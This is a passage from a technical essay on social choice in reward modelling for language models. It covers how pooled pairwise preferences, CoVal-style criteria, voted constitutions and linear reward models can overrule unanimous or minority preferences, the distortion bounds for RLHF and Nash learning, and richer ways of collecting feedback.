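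This formula could reproduce the paint example. If each rater gives +6 to the warning they want and −5 to each of the others, every warning averages about −1.3, and the answer with no warning scores highest. Raters could prevent this by writing new criteria. If just one rater added "include at least one warning" and rated it +10, an answer with one warning would score highest.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria often conflict, so no single response could reasonably meet them all. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the positively rated criteria include both avoiding religious commentary and adding Islamic context. They also note that a response with a full score would sometimes be too long. The length problem resembles another of Grandi's examples, in which each voter approves two of three items, each item wins a majority, and the three together exceed a budget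 that every voter had respected. A shorter version of CoVal keeps at most four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt.

In a follow-up study, participants preferred the response with the higher CoVal score a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Adding up ratings of separate criteria therefore partly predicts which whole response people prefer, but they may not find the highest-scoring response acceptable. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a diagnostic tool, so CoVal is not evidence that OpenAI trains models this way.

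### Votes on constitutional principles

Developers have trained a model on principles that people voted on one at a time. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model learns from comparisons based on a written list of principles, called a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had 1,002 American adults propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. After moderation, 275 statements remained, and participants cast an average of 34 votes each. The researchers turned the statements with the broadest support into a constitution and trained a model on it.

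They divided participants into two groups by voting pattern, estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, and multiplied the two shares. To be chosen, a statement needed a product of about 0.72 rather than a simple majority, so one that was equally popular in both groups needed about 85 per cent support in each. Neither group was tiny, so this threshold also implies average support of well over 75 per cent among all participants. That would have ruled out Anscombe's paradox for the chosen set if everyone had voted on every statement.

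It would not guarantee that anyone agreed with the whole constitution, which contained up to 95 distinct ideas. If each participant had an independent 85 per cent chance of agreeing with each idea, a given participant's chance of agreeing with all 95 would be about one in five million. As with the 28 propositions in California, it would not be a problem in itself if no participant agreed with every idea.

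Conflicts between principles are a more serious difficulty. People may agree that a model should be both frank and kind, but disagree about what it should do when it cannot be both. Huang and colleagues selected each principle independently and left the model to make these trade-offs, although they write that choosing these trade-offs will need "much more human input and care". Raters' comparisons showed no significant difference in helpfulness between their model and one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. This suggests that the process did not make the model generally worse, but comparing two models cannot show whether people found either model's answers acceptable.

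Conitzer and colleagues suggest using principles in another way, as voters that rank whole responses. Under the Borda rule, a response could not then win if every principle ranked the same alternative above it. People might still all prefer another response to the winner if the principles left out something they cared about or gave it too little weight.

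## Reward models that overrule a unanimous preference

A reward model that can score each response independently ranks one response above another whenever all the raters prefer it, as the Borda rule does. But real reward models compute all their scores from the same parameters. When raters disagree about many pairs, the parameters that fit those pairs best can rank another pair in the opposite order to the one all the raters chose.

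### Scores that share weights

In a typical reward model, all the layers before the last turn each response into a list of numbers, called features or an embedding. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

r(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + θ₂x₂(y) + … + θ_d x_d(y)

Here x₁(y) to x_d(y) are the features of response y, and θ₁ to θ_d are the weights. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies the case in which the features are fixed and training adjusts only the weights, a setting it calls linear social choice. Each rater has personal weights and ranks responses by the totals they give, so the model could represent any single rater perfectly. The developer sees every rater's choice on every pair and picks the weights that minimise

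L(θ) = Σ n(y, z) × ℓ(r(z) − r(y))

where n(y, z) is the number of raters who prefer y to z, and ℓ is a loss function. Setting ℓ(t) = ln(1 + exp(t)) gives the Bradley–Terry fit.

Sharing weights limits which rankings are possible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature, valued at 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight in the opposite order, so the model can't produce the other four of the six possible rankings. Barring special alignments, d features are enough to rank d + 1 responses in any order. Reward models typically have a few thousand features, while OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT ranked more than 100,000 responses.

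### A unanimous pair in the wrong order

Suppose a user asks how to restart a router, and raters compare four answers. One is plain, and another adds "Good luck!" to the plain answer. A friendly answer is 100 words longer than the plain one, and a long friendly answer is 200 words longer. The reward model uses two features, extra length (in hundreds of words) and warmth. Two-thirds of the raters subtract 1 point for each extra hundred words and add 0.75 for each unit of warmth. The other third add 1 point for each extra hundred words and 0.5 for each unit of warmth.

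| | Extra length | Warmth | Value to two-thirds | Value to one-third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with "Good luck!" | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.011 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 1.5 | −0.48 |
| Long friendly | 2 | 1 | −1.25 | 2.5 | −0.88 |

Every rater prefers the plain answer with "Good luck!" to the same answer without it. The version with "Good luck!" also has the highest Borda score, 0.78, so an unrestricted fit would rank it first. The linear Bradley–Terry fit instead ranks the version without "Good luck!" first, with weights of about −0.40 for length and −0.08 for warmth.

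The weight for warmth is negative although every rater likes warmth. Raters disagree about five of the six pairs, and in each the shorter answer wins by two to one. In four of the five, the longer answer is also the warmer one, so a negative weight for warmth helps fit the votes. The unanimous pair pushes the weight up only slightly, because its two answers have almost the same features. Swapping their fitted scores would reduce the loss on that pair only from about 0.70 to 0.69.

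The model could fit the unanimous pair better by using much larger weights, but the other pairs prevent this. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Where raters agree, the loss keeps falling as the preferred response's lead grows. Where they disagree, a large lead for either response fits some of the votes very badly. If the disputed pairs cover all the directions in which features can vary, they limit the overall size of the weights. Pairs that come up often, or whose responses have very different features, then have the most influence on how this limited weight is distributed across features.

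An explicit limit on the weights can also make a reward model overrule a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case with one rater and three responses in which such a limit makes the best-fitting model contradict one of the rater's choices.

In the router example, the reversal depends on the two plain answers being very similar. If the addition were ten words long and had 0.2 units of warmth, the fit would score the answer with the addition only 0.001 higher than the plain answer.

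A reward model can also overrule a unanimous preference between quite different responses if raters seldom compare them. Suppose the "Good luck!" version is replaced with an answer that is 50 words longer than the plain one and as warm as the friendly ones, and all the raters prefer this new answer to the plain one. They compare the plain, friendly and long answers equally often, but compare the new answer only with the plain one. The fitted model still ranks the plain answer higher if the unanimous pair makes up less than about 3 per cent of the comparisons. If the pair is very rare, the new answer scores about 0.23 lower than the plain one. Because a reward model learns one set of weights from thousands of prompts, any one pair is a tiny share of its data. The raters' agreement would have much influence only if they also agreed about similar pairs on other prompts.

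Training the policy then amplifies the plain answer's lead of 0.011 over the "Good luck!" version. If the two start out equally likely, the plain answer, though worse, becomes about 6 per cent more common than the other when β is 5, and tens of thousands of times as common when β is 1,000.

### What the theorem says

Ge and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible for a broad class of loss functions. For any loss in the class, some combination of features and raters makes the fitted linear reward rank a response above one that every rater prefers to it. The loss must be non-negative and convex, and must be able to fall below its value when the two responses have equal rewards. It must also either never decrease as the rejected response's reward rises relative to the preferred response's, or be strictly convex, meaning that it has no straight sections. The class includes the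 Bradley–Terry loss, the exponential loss and the hinge loss, which stops falling once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

The proof starts with three responses, each described by two features: a is (2, 1), b is (1, 1) and c is (0, 0). A majority ranks them a, b, c, and everyone else ranks them c, b, a. Ge and colleagues show that, if the majority is a suitable size, the best weight for the first feature is above some positive number and the best weight for the second is below some fixed number.

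They then add a near-copy of each response. The copies a′ and b′ have a small amount ε less of the first feature. The copy c′ also has ε less of the first feature, but has δε more of the second, where δ is between 0 and 1. The majority ranks the six responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the others rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a, so everyone prefers c′ to c. If δ is small enough, the weights fitted to the original three responses make the loss on the first feature outweigh the gain on the second. Adding copies that are close enough to the originals barely changes the best weights, so c still scores higher than c′.

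The printed proof contains a slip, which Nasipuri and colleagues say can be corrected. It assigns the majority weights of (1, 1), but these would rank c above c′. Weights of (1, 2/δ) produce the intended ranking, with c′ above c.

With a two-thirds majority, ε of 0.1 and δ of 0.5, the Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.93 for a, 0.89 for a′, 0.51 for b, 0.47 for b′, 0 for c and −0.04 for c′. The reversed pair, c and c′, is at the bottom, and the majority's favourite still scores highest. The theorem covers only the order of a pair, but the router example, which uses a variant of the same construction, shows that a Pareto-dominated response can also come first.

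On the same six responses, the fitted ranking violates a second condition, pairwise majority consistency, which requires it to match the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so. A majority shares one complete ranking that a linear reward could reproduce exactly, but the fit returns a different one.

The construction works with ordinary features and coherent raters. It needs only two features and two groups, and Hollender and Kraiczy reduce the number of responses to four. With two features, three responses are too few unless they lie on a straight line, because the model could otherwise score each one freely. The only unusual thing about the features in the router example is that the longer answers are also warmer, and such correlations are common. But the theorem shows only that suitable cases exist, not how often they occur in real data, and Ge and colleagues describe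 their results as theoretical.

Complete agreement among many raters is also rare. Halpern and colleagues accept this, but argue that unanimity still matters as a test because it is the strongest signal of consensus raters can give. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity is more realistic when the voters are a few written principles. In that case, a reward model could prefer the less helpful and more toxic of two responses, even though it learned from comparisons that favoured the other response on both counts.

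### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy show that using a model that can do more than add up weighted features does not remove the problem if the model's size is fixed in advance. They first consider rewards that are polynomials in the features, which can include squares, products and higher powers. For every maximum degree k, they construct k(k + 1) + 2 responses for which the best-fitting polynomial reverses a unanimous preference. This takes four responses at degree 1, the linear case, and 112 at degree 10. Two features and three raters are enough at every degree.

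They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant and outputs the result, or zero if it is negative. For every number of hidden units from two up, there is a finite limit on the parameters and a set of responses for which the best network reverses a unanimous preference.

This partly answers the question of whether training the features would help. The hidden units are trained features, so training features does not guarantee that the model will respect a unanimous preference. But the network's inputs are still fixed, whereas developers often train the whole language model along with its last layer. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat the linear model as a convenient special case. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their results extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of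 network used in language models, provided that the network's size is fixed and the embeddings are frozen.

Both proofs fix the size of the model first and then find more responses than it can score separately. If the set of responses were fixed first, a developer could use a network large enough to score each one separately. The unrestricted guarantee would then apply to those responses, but not to new ones.

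*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that more detailed features also have a cost. It compares a reward model with an ideal predictor that knows the true win rate for every pair, and splits the model's extra loss into two parts:

extra loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss arises because the features do not distinguish some responses that raters treat differently. The agreement cost arises because no set of scores can reproduce the win rates that the features do capture, for example when those win rates form a Condorcet cycle. More detailed features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by capturing more cycles. The same split applies to DPO.

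The paper illustrates this with three responses in a cycle, each beating the next in two-thirds of comparisons. If the features do not distinguish the first response from the third, the model must give those two the same score. Features that distinguish all three remove this constraint, but no scores can fit the cycle. The total loss is the same in both cases because the model does best by predicting a tie for every pair.

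If a model can assign any score to each response its features distinguish, adding features cannot raise the lowest total loss it can achieve, because it can give the new features no effect. The researchers found that total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, both in synthetic data and in real preferences such as joke ratings and sushi rankings. If each larger set of features includes the smaller ones, that pattern must come from how they fitted or restricted the scores. It is therefore weak evidence for preferring coarse features.

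The paper also shows that repeatedly updating the features, the scores and the mix of responses does not necessarily reduce the embedding error or the frequency of cycles. But the paper is about cycles, and richer features can make unanimous preferences easier to respect even if they reveal more cycles.

### Adapting a voting rule

Training on majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that no rule using only the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences. Sometimes no linear reward matches the majority on every pair, so the model has to reverse at least one majority choice. A majority label is the same whether the majority was narrow or unanimous, so the labels can't be used to identify which reversals would go against every rater.

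Other standard rules can also overrule a unanimous preference. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the raters' pairwise choices. It respects unanimity when any ranking is available, but may not when the choice is limited to rankings that a linear reward can produce.

Ge and colleagues therefore adapt the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins. For first place, their version picks the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could rank first without reversing any unanimous preference. It then fills second place in the same way, keeping the first choice fixed, and continues down the ranking.

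This rule satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. In the router example, it returns the majority's ranking, with the "Good luck!" version first, but the other third of the raters have no influence on the result. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether pairwise majority consistency is desirable in such cases. When there are two groups with different weights, it can require the model to switch from one group's weights to the other's as soon as the majority changes, though a developer might prefer something in between.

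The rule also needs the majority's choice on each pair of responses and a list of the pairs on which everyone agrees, which is more information than developers usually have. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from samples, but a sample cannot establish that everyone agrees. The number of optimisation problems to solve can grow with the square of the number of responses. If no linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences, the rule returns nothing. Ge and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that each rater's ranking is linear in the features.

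### Allowing exceptions to the linear score

Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They give each response an individual correction, called slack, on top of its linear score:

score = linear score + slack

With enough slack, any ranking is possible. The method looks for the smallest total slack that puts the preferred response ahead, by a set margin, in every pair decided unanimously or by a majority. If the majority's choices form cycles, the method first drops enough of them to break the cycles, but it never drops a unanimous choice.

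The corrected scores satisfy both conditions, but new responses have no slack values, so a developer can score them only with the linear part, which may still reverse some pairs. A second version of the method therefore adds a penalty for each pair that the linear part ranks wrongly or scores too closely. This reduces the number of reversals but increases the slack, and some reversals may remain.

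In simulations with 11 raters, 50 responses and 25 features, this second version reversed fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the Bradley–Terry fit. The gap widened as the raters' rankings became more varied.

The researchers also used real rankings from a Google DeepMind project, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They turned the statements into 768 features with a standard text-embedding model, and reduced the number of features in some tests. The table shows the percentage of pairs reversed by the linear rewards from the Bradley–Terry fit (BT) and the second version of the new method. "Majority pairs" excludes unanimous ones.

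| Statements | Features | Unanimous pairs, BT | Unanimous pairs, new method | Majority pairs, BT | Majority pairs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 14.9 | 13.7 | 36.5 | 32.5 |
| 400 | 100 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 29.0 | 17.3 |
| 2,000 | 150 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 26.4 | 16.1 |
| 2,000 | 768 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 22.7 | 1.7 |

For a given number of statements, both methods reversed fewer unanimous preferences when they had more features, as the theory suggests. The new method always did better than the Bradley–Terry fit on majority pairs. On unanimous pairs, it did much better with all 768 features, but the Bradley–Terry fit did better in five of the eight tests with compressed features. A likely reason is that the Bradley–Terry loss gives a five-to-none vote more weight than a three-to-two vote, while the new method penalises errors on both in the same way.

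The large advantage at 768 features may be overstated, because the researchers counted reversals on the same rankings they had used for fitting. With 768 weights and only 500 groups of four statements, a flexible method can fit many rankings by chance. The researchers also stopped fitting the Bradley–Terry model after at most 100 steps and kept each weight between −1 and 1, so some of that model's reversals may reflect an incomplete or restricted fit.

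Not all of these reversals come from the mechanism in the theorem, either. Ge and colleagues assume that the features capture every rater's preferences, but a general-purpose text embedding may omit whatever made all five people prefer one statement. The percentages therefore combine the effects of disputed comparisons and missing features.

### Changing the comparisons

Developers can also keep the usual loss and change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. They prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the arrows all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and many others, as long as at least two raters differ in their weights. It also covers comparisons that raters never made, but pairwise majority consistency can still fail.

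The proof relies on symmetry. When the arrows are evenly spread, the loss for each rater depends only on the size of the fitted weights and how closely their direction matches that of that rater's weights. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, turning them towards the preferred direction would bring them closer to every rater's weights. This would lower the loss for every rater, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

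Both conditions on the arrows matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail if the directions are uniform but the arrows are longer in some directions than in others. Developers can easily correct this by rescaling each feature difference to the same length before computing the loss.

Covering the directions evenly is harder. In the router example, raters never compared two answers of equal length that differed in warmth. If every rater also compared the plain answer with an equally short one with a full unit of warmth, the fit would put the "Good luck!" version ahead of the plain one. With thousands of features, there are far too many directions to cover this way, and the responses a model tends to write may provide no comparisons along many of them. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the existing comparisons or collecting new ones where coverage is poor, but they leave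 open how many comparisons this would take.

If developers knew each rater's weights, they could average them. An average of linear rewards never reverses a preference that all the raters share. In the router example, averaging would give warmth a weight of about 0.67 and length about −0.33, so the "Good luck!" version would rank above the plain answer. But estimating each rater's weights requires records of who made each choice, which pooled datasets usually lack.

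## What pairwise comparisons do not record

A pairwise comparison records which of two responses a rater picked, but not whether the rater finds either one acceptable or how strongly they prefer their pick. Naming the rater behind every choice wouldn't supply this information, and without it a developer can't tell a good compromise from a bad one.

### One set of rankings, two sets of values

In the poem example, half the raters rank the critique (A) first, the vague mixture (C) second, the padded mixture (D) third and the encouragement (B) last. The other half swap A and B. Suppose a rater's favourite is worth 1 to them, D is worth 0.2, and the other group's favourite is worth 0. C can then be worth anything between 0.2 and 1 without changing anyone's ranking. The table shows each response's average value across all raters.

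| | A, critique | B, encouragement | C, vague mixture | D, padded mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If C is worth 0.3 to everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| If C is worth 0.6 to everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If C is worth 0.3, a model that always writes the critique does better on average than one that always writes C. If C is worth 0.6, C is the best choice. Raters who always pick the response they value more give the same answers in both cases, so even full rankings from every rater would not show which case is true.

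Knowing the values would not be enough to tell which responses are acceptable, because that also depends on the lowest value raters will accept. If they accept anything worth at least 0.5, they all accept C when it is worth 0.6 and all reject it when it is worth 0.3. If they accept only responses worth at least 0.7, nobody accepts C in either case, even though it has the highest average when it is worth 0.6.

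Strength of preference matters most when a small group cares a great deal, as in the Pell Grant example. Siththaranjan and colleagues suppose that 80 per cent of the students come from high-income families. If information about the grant makes a response 1 point less valuable to each of these students, because it displaces something more useful to them, and g points more valuable to each low-income student, the average value changes by 0.2g − 0.8. Including the information is therefore better on average if g is more than 4. With g at 20 the average rises by 3.2 points, and with g at 2 it falls by 0.4, but in both cases the comparisons favour leaving the information out by four to one.

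A model fitted to numerical ratings with squared error would learn the average rating, so it would favour the information when g is 20. But this works only if a point means the same to every rater.

### Why pooled choices do not reveal the average

So far the raters have made no mistakes. If they sometimes do, the share who choose y over z is

p(y, z) = average over raters of F(u(y) − u(z))

where u is a rater's utility and F, called the link, turns a difference in utility into a chance of choosing y. In the Bradley–Terry model, F is the logistic function. If F were a straight line, ½ + ct for some positive c, the equation would become

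p(y, z) = ½ + c × (average utility of y − average utility of z)

and the response with the higher average would always win more than half the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues explain that with any other link, the pooled choices can't reliably identify the response with the higher average, even with only two responses and unlimited data.

Under the logistic link, if 30 per cent of raters value response y 4 points above response z, they choose y 98 per cent of the time. If the other 70 per cent value y 0.88 points below z, they choose y 29 per cent of the time. Response y then wins half its comparisons, although its average value is 0.58 points higher than z's. If the responses are swapped, so that z has the few strong supporters, the comparisons still split evenly but z has the higher average. A method that uses only the pooled choices therefore cannot correctly identify the higher-average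 response in both populations.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a result of this kind for raters who never make mistakes, and Procaccia and colleagues extended it to Bradley–Terry raters. Shirali and colleagues generalised it to any continuous model of choice, except one in which the probability of choosing an option rises linearly with its advantage in utility. That exception is possible only if differences in utility are limited, because a probability cannot go above one.

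The logistic curve is nearly straight close to zero, so the problem is mild when raters choose almost at random. A number η, which multiplies each difference in utility, measures how sharply raters' choices respond to what they value. With η at 1, a rater picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 73 per cent of the time, and with η at 10, almost always.

If C is worth 0.3 in the poem example, A and B have the highest average. With η at 1, the Borda scores are 0.54 for A and 0.48 for C, and the fitted model correctly ranks A higher. With η at 10, the scores are 0.53 for A and 0.56 for C, and the model gets the order wrong. Raters' mistakes are useful here because they are more common when two responses are close in value. C is only slightly better than D, and with η at 1 it wins 52 per cent of their comparisons. More careful raters choose C more often, which hides how small the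 difference is.

### How much value the missing information can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = highest average utility any policy could achieve / average utility of the trained policy

A ratio of 1 means nothing is lost. If C is worth 0.3 and the policy always writes it, the ratio is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. The distortion of a training method is its worst ratio over all possible populations of raters. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each rater follows their own Bradley–Terry model with the same η (which they write as β), and that comparisons are unlimited. They also treat each prompt separately and let every response have its own score.

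They first consider training with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. If each rater makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

K = (η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival beats on average, achieves exactly K. Standard RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score, and its distortion is always above K but never above K². For large η, it is at least about η, or twice K.

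| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | K | K² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The population behind the lower bound resembles the Pell Grant example. Suppose η is 5 and one special response is worth 1 to about 20 per cent of raters and nothing to the rest. Every other response is worth 0.1 to the other 80 per cent and nothing to the minority. The group sizes are chosen so that every pair of responses splits the raters evenly, so a developer can only guess which response is special. The special response is worth 0.20 on average, and each of the others is worth 0.08.

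K is the logistic curve's slope at the centre divided by its average slope from the centre out to the largest possible difference. It limits the error in inferring average utility from a win rate. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy, so the proof has to convert a win rate into utilities only once. RLHF compares two responses by how they do against all the others, so its proof makes the conversion twice, which produces the K².

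In the poem example, with η at 10 and C worth 0.3, RLHF without a penalty always writes C. Nash learning writes only A and B, because each beats C in 52 per cent of comparisons. If C is worth 0.6, both methods write C. Nash learning's advantage disappears as raters stop making mistakes, because A and C then tie.

Distortion is a limited measure of the harm. It compares averages, so a policy with low distortion may still produce responses that nobody accepts. It also depends on where the zero of the rating scale is set. Adding one point to every rater's value for every response would change the ratio from 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, to 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15, even though the raters would make the same choices.

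### When the comparisons do not match the starting model

In practice, training penalises drift from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy that stays equally close to that model. Nash learning still has a distortion of at most K, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η.

Their example has three responses, a, b and c, with η set at 10. One rater in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. All the other raters value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, so the average value of a is about 500 times that of b. Both nearly always lose to c, but b's few supporters give it about 2.5 wins in every 10,000 comparisons with c, while a gets 2.2. If c appears in the data 30,000 times as often as a or b, these rare wins determine how a and b rank, and b scores higher. In a direct comparison a would beat b 73 per cent of the time, but the data contain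 hardly any comparisons between the two.

This mistake would not matter if the policy could write c, which has the highest score. But suppose the starting model writes a and b equally often and almost never writes c, and the limit on drift keeps c rare. Training then moves almost all the probability to b.

The example depends on an extreme mismatch between the responses that raters compare and the responses the starting model writes. In their 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. For RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps the scores within a fixed range, they find that distortion grows roughly in proportion to η × B over a representative range of penalty strengths. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting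 model's output. In the example above, a and b are about 15,000 times as common in the starting model's output as in the comparisons, so B is at least 9.6.

If the two distributions match, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant multiple of η, and so within a constant factor of the best possible. Developers who collect comparisons of their own starting model's responses therefore have more assurance than those who reuse a public dataset of other models' responses. Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, even for a fixed η, if developers do not draw the two responses in each pair independently.

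### Asking each rater more than one question

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies what a forced choice between two responses can hide. If 70 per cent of the choices favour one response, y, as many as 60 per cent of the raters may have had no preference and picked at random, while the other 40 per cent wanted y. Or every rater may have had a firm preference, and 30 per cent of them wanted the other response. Anonymous choices can't distinguish these cases, but some of the missing information is easy to collect.

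Asking the same rater the same question twice shows whether disagreement between raters is persistent. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of choices favoured a short answer, either because every rater chose it 60 per cent of the time or because 60 per cent of raters always chose it. Two different raters would disagree 48 per cent of the time in both cases. One rater asked twice would also give different answers 48 per cent of the time in the first case, but never in the second. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates measures how much raters' stable tendencies vary. They assume that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, so a rater who remembers a random pick and repeats it would seem to have a firm preference. They tested the method only on synthetic data.

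Asking two different questions can reveal more than repeating one if responses have a known structure. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume that each rater values a response by a weighted sum of its features, that the squares of each rater's weights add up to one, and that developers can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. Under these assumptions, one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

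This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the equal lengths limit how strong anyone's preferences can be. A low-income student could care more than others about the grant only by caring less about everything else. If some people have more at stake overall, the method would underestimate how much they gain or lose.

One comparison per rater still doesn't show how unequally raters value a response. If half the raters like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly, every comparison splits them evenly. The same happens if they are equally divided over formality, so the developer can't tell what they disagree about. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater reveal the distribution of raters' weights on these features, because they show which pairs of choices the same rater makes. A developer could then choose a response worth 2 to every rater over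 one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest, although the averages are equal.

The training method also has to take into account which answers came from the same rater. Gölz and colleagues show that without a drift penalty, neither RLHF nor Nash learning can guarantee a distortion below K, however many comparisons each rater makes, because both methods pool the comparisons across raters.

Asking raters to choose the best of three responses can reveal preferences that pairwise comparisons miss. If raters compare A, B and C from the poem example in pairs, every pair ties, just as it would if they picked at random. When they see all three together, half choose A, half choose B and nobody chooses C, whereas random picks would give each a third. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. The paper assumes that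 raters' utilities follow a joint normal distribution, in which someone who likes one response may be more or less likely to like another. Under this assumption, these correlations can be identified from best-of-three choices but not from pairwise choices.

Even then, the utilities are known only up to a shift and a change of scale. Like ordinary fitted scores, they have no absolute level, so they can't show which responses a rater would accept. If raters made no mistakes, best-of-three choices also wouldn't distinguish the two versions of the poem example, because the rankings alone would determine those choices. Methods that recover strength of preference from choices rely on assumptions about how utilities vary.

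### Measuring how strong a preference is

A more direct approach is to ask raters whether their preference is strong. Suppose raters call a preference strong when the two responses differ in value by at least 0.5. If C is worth 0.3, those who want a critique strongly prefer it to C, but only weakly prefer C to the encouragement. If C is worth 0.6, the first preference is weak and the second is strong. Under the assumptions of Ge and colleagues, one graded question per rater is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. Some interfaces already collect strength ratings that could be used for this, but the ratings are comparable only if raters mean roughly the same thing by "strong".

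Developers could also record how long raters take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster. In the standard form of this model, if a rater already chooses the better response 98 per cent of the time, doubling the strength of their preference raises that figure only to 99.97 per cent but cuts their average decision time by nearly half.

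The paper shows how to use response times to recover the average preference of an anonymous group whose members want different things. All raters must need equally strong evidence before deciding, but the method can estimate this shared threshold, called the boundary, from the data. The method could be hard to apply to long texts, because a slow choice may reflect slow reading or an interruption. Standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times, although the paper argues that recording them would take little effort.

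### Asking whether a response is acceptable

None of these questions shows whether a rater would accept a response. Developers can find out by asking raters for a yes or no on each response separately, as *Hidden Consensus* did. In the poem example, this would distinguish a C that nobody accepts from one that everybody accepts. The answers don't show which of two acceptable responses a rater prefers, and each rater has to apply a reasonably steady standard. Developers also need to record which rater gave each answer. If half the raters accept A and half accept B, these may be the same people, in which case the other raters accept neither.

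Another possibility is to let raters reject every response on offer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) builds a reward model around this "outside option", which always has a score of zero. When a rater sees responses y and z, the model predicts

P(choose y) = exp(r(y)) / [1 + exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))]

P(reject both) = 1 / [1 + exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))]

A positive score therefore means that raters would accept the response more than half the time if their only other option were to reject it.

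Suppose 100 raters see the same two responses. If 15 choose y, 5 choose z and 80 reject both, the fitted scores relative to rejecting both are −1.67 for y and −2.77 for z. If 60 choose y, 20 choose z and 20 reject both, the scores are 1.10 and 0. In both cases, three in four of the raters who choose a response choose y, and y leads by 1.10 points. An ordinary reward model would learn only that lead. Letting raters reject both also shows that, in the first case, most of them find neither response good enough.

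If nobody accepts C or D in the poem example, nobody chooses them, so their scores fall without limit while A and B stay ahead. The outside option therefore prevents the failure that ordinary comparisons caused. But the score still pools all the raters' judgements, so a response that half the raters always accept and half always reject can get the same score as one that every rater is unsure about. The model also assumes that adding another response doesn't change the relative chances of choosing the existing ones, which the paper calls tolerable for a fixed prompt but not for tasks with closely related options.

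Some existing projects offer a similar option with a narrower meaning. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines let raters mark that neither response is valid, but only for egregious problems, such as when both responses are wrong or ignore the instructions. If both follow the prompt without a critical error, raters must state a preference even if they dislike both. A rater who disliked two vague but accurate comments on a poem would probably still have to choose one as better.

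A general option to abstain is less informative, because raters may use it when both responses are good, when both are bad, or when they can't compare them. Saravanan and colleagues count all three cases as one category. The evaluation guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) separate "Tie" from "Both Fail". But evaluators used these guidelines to compare models that were already trained, so the project doesn't show what the distinction would add to training.

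Developers can also collect absolute judgements and then leave them out of the main result. *Command A* (2025), a report by the company Cohere on its language model, describes evaluations in which annotators scored each of two responses from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect) and then said which they preferred. The researchers compared models by their win rates, counting each tie as half a win. A tie between two flawed responses therefore counted the same as a tie between two perfect ones.

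## Evidence from raters and trained models

To measure how often training produces an output that no rater accepts, researchers would have to train a model on raters' pooled judgements and then ask each of those raters whether they accept its outputs. Existing studies cover parts of this. Some ask people which responses they accept but don't train a model, while others train a model but evaluate it in some other way.

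### What raters accept

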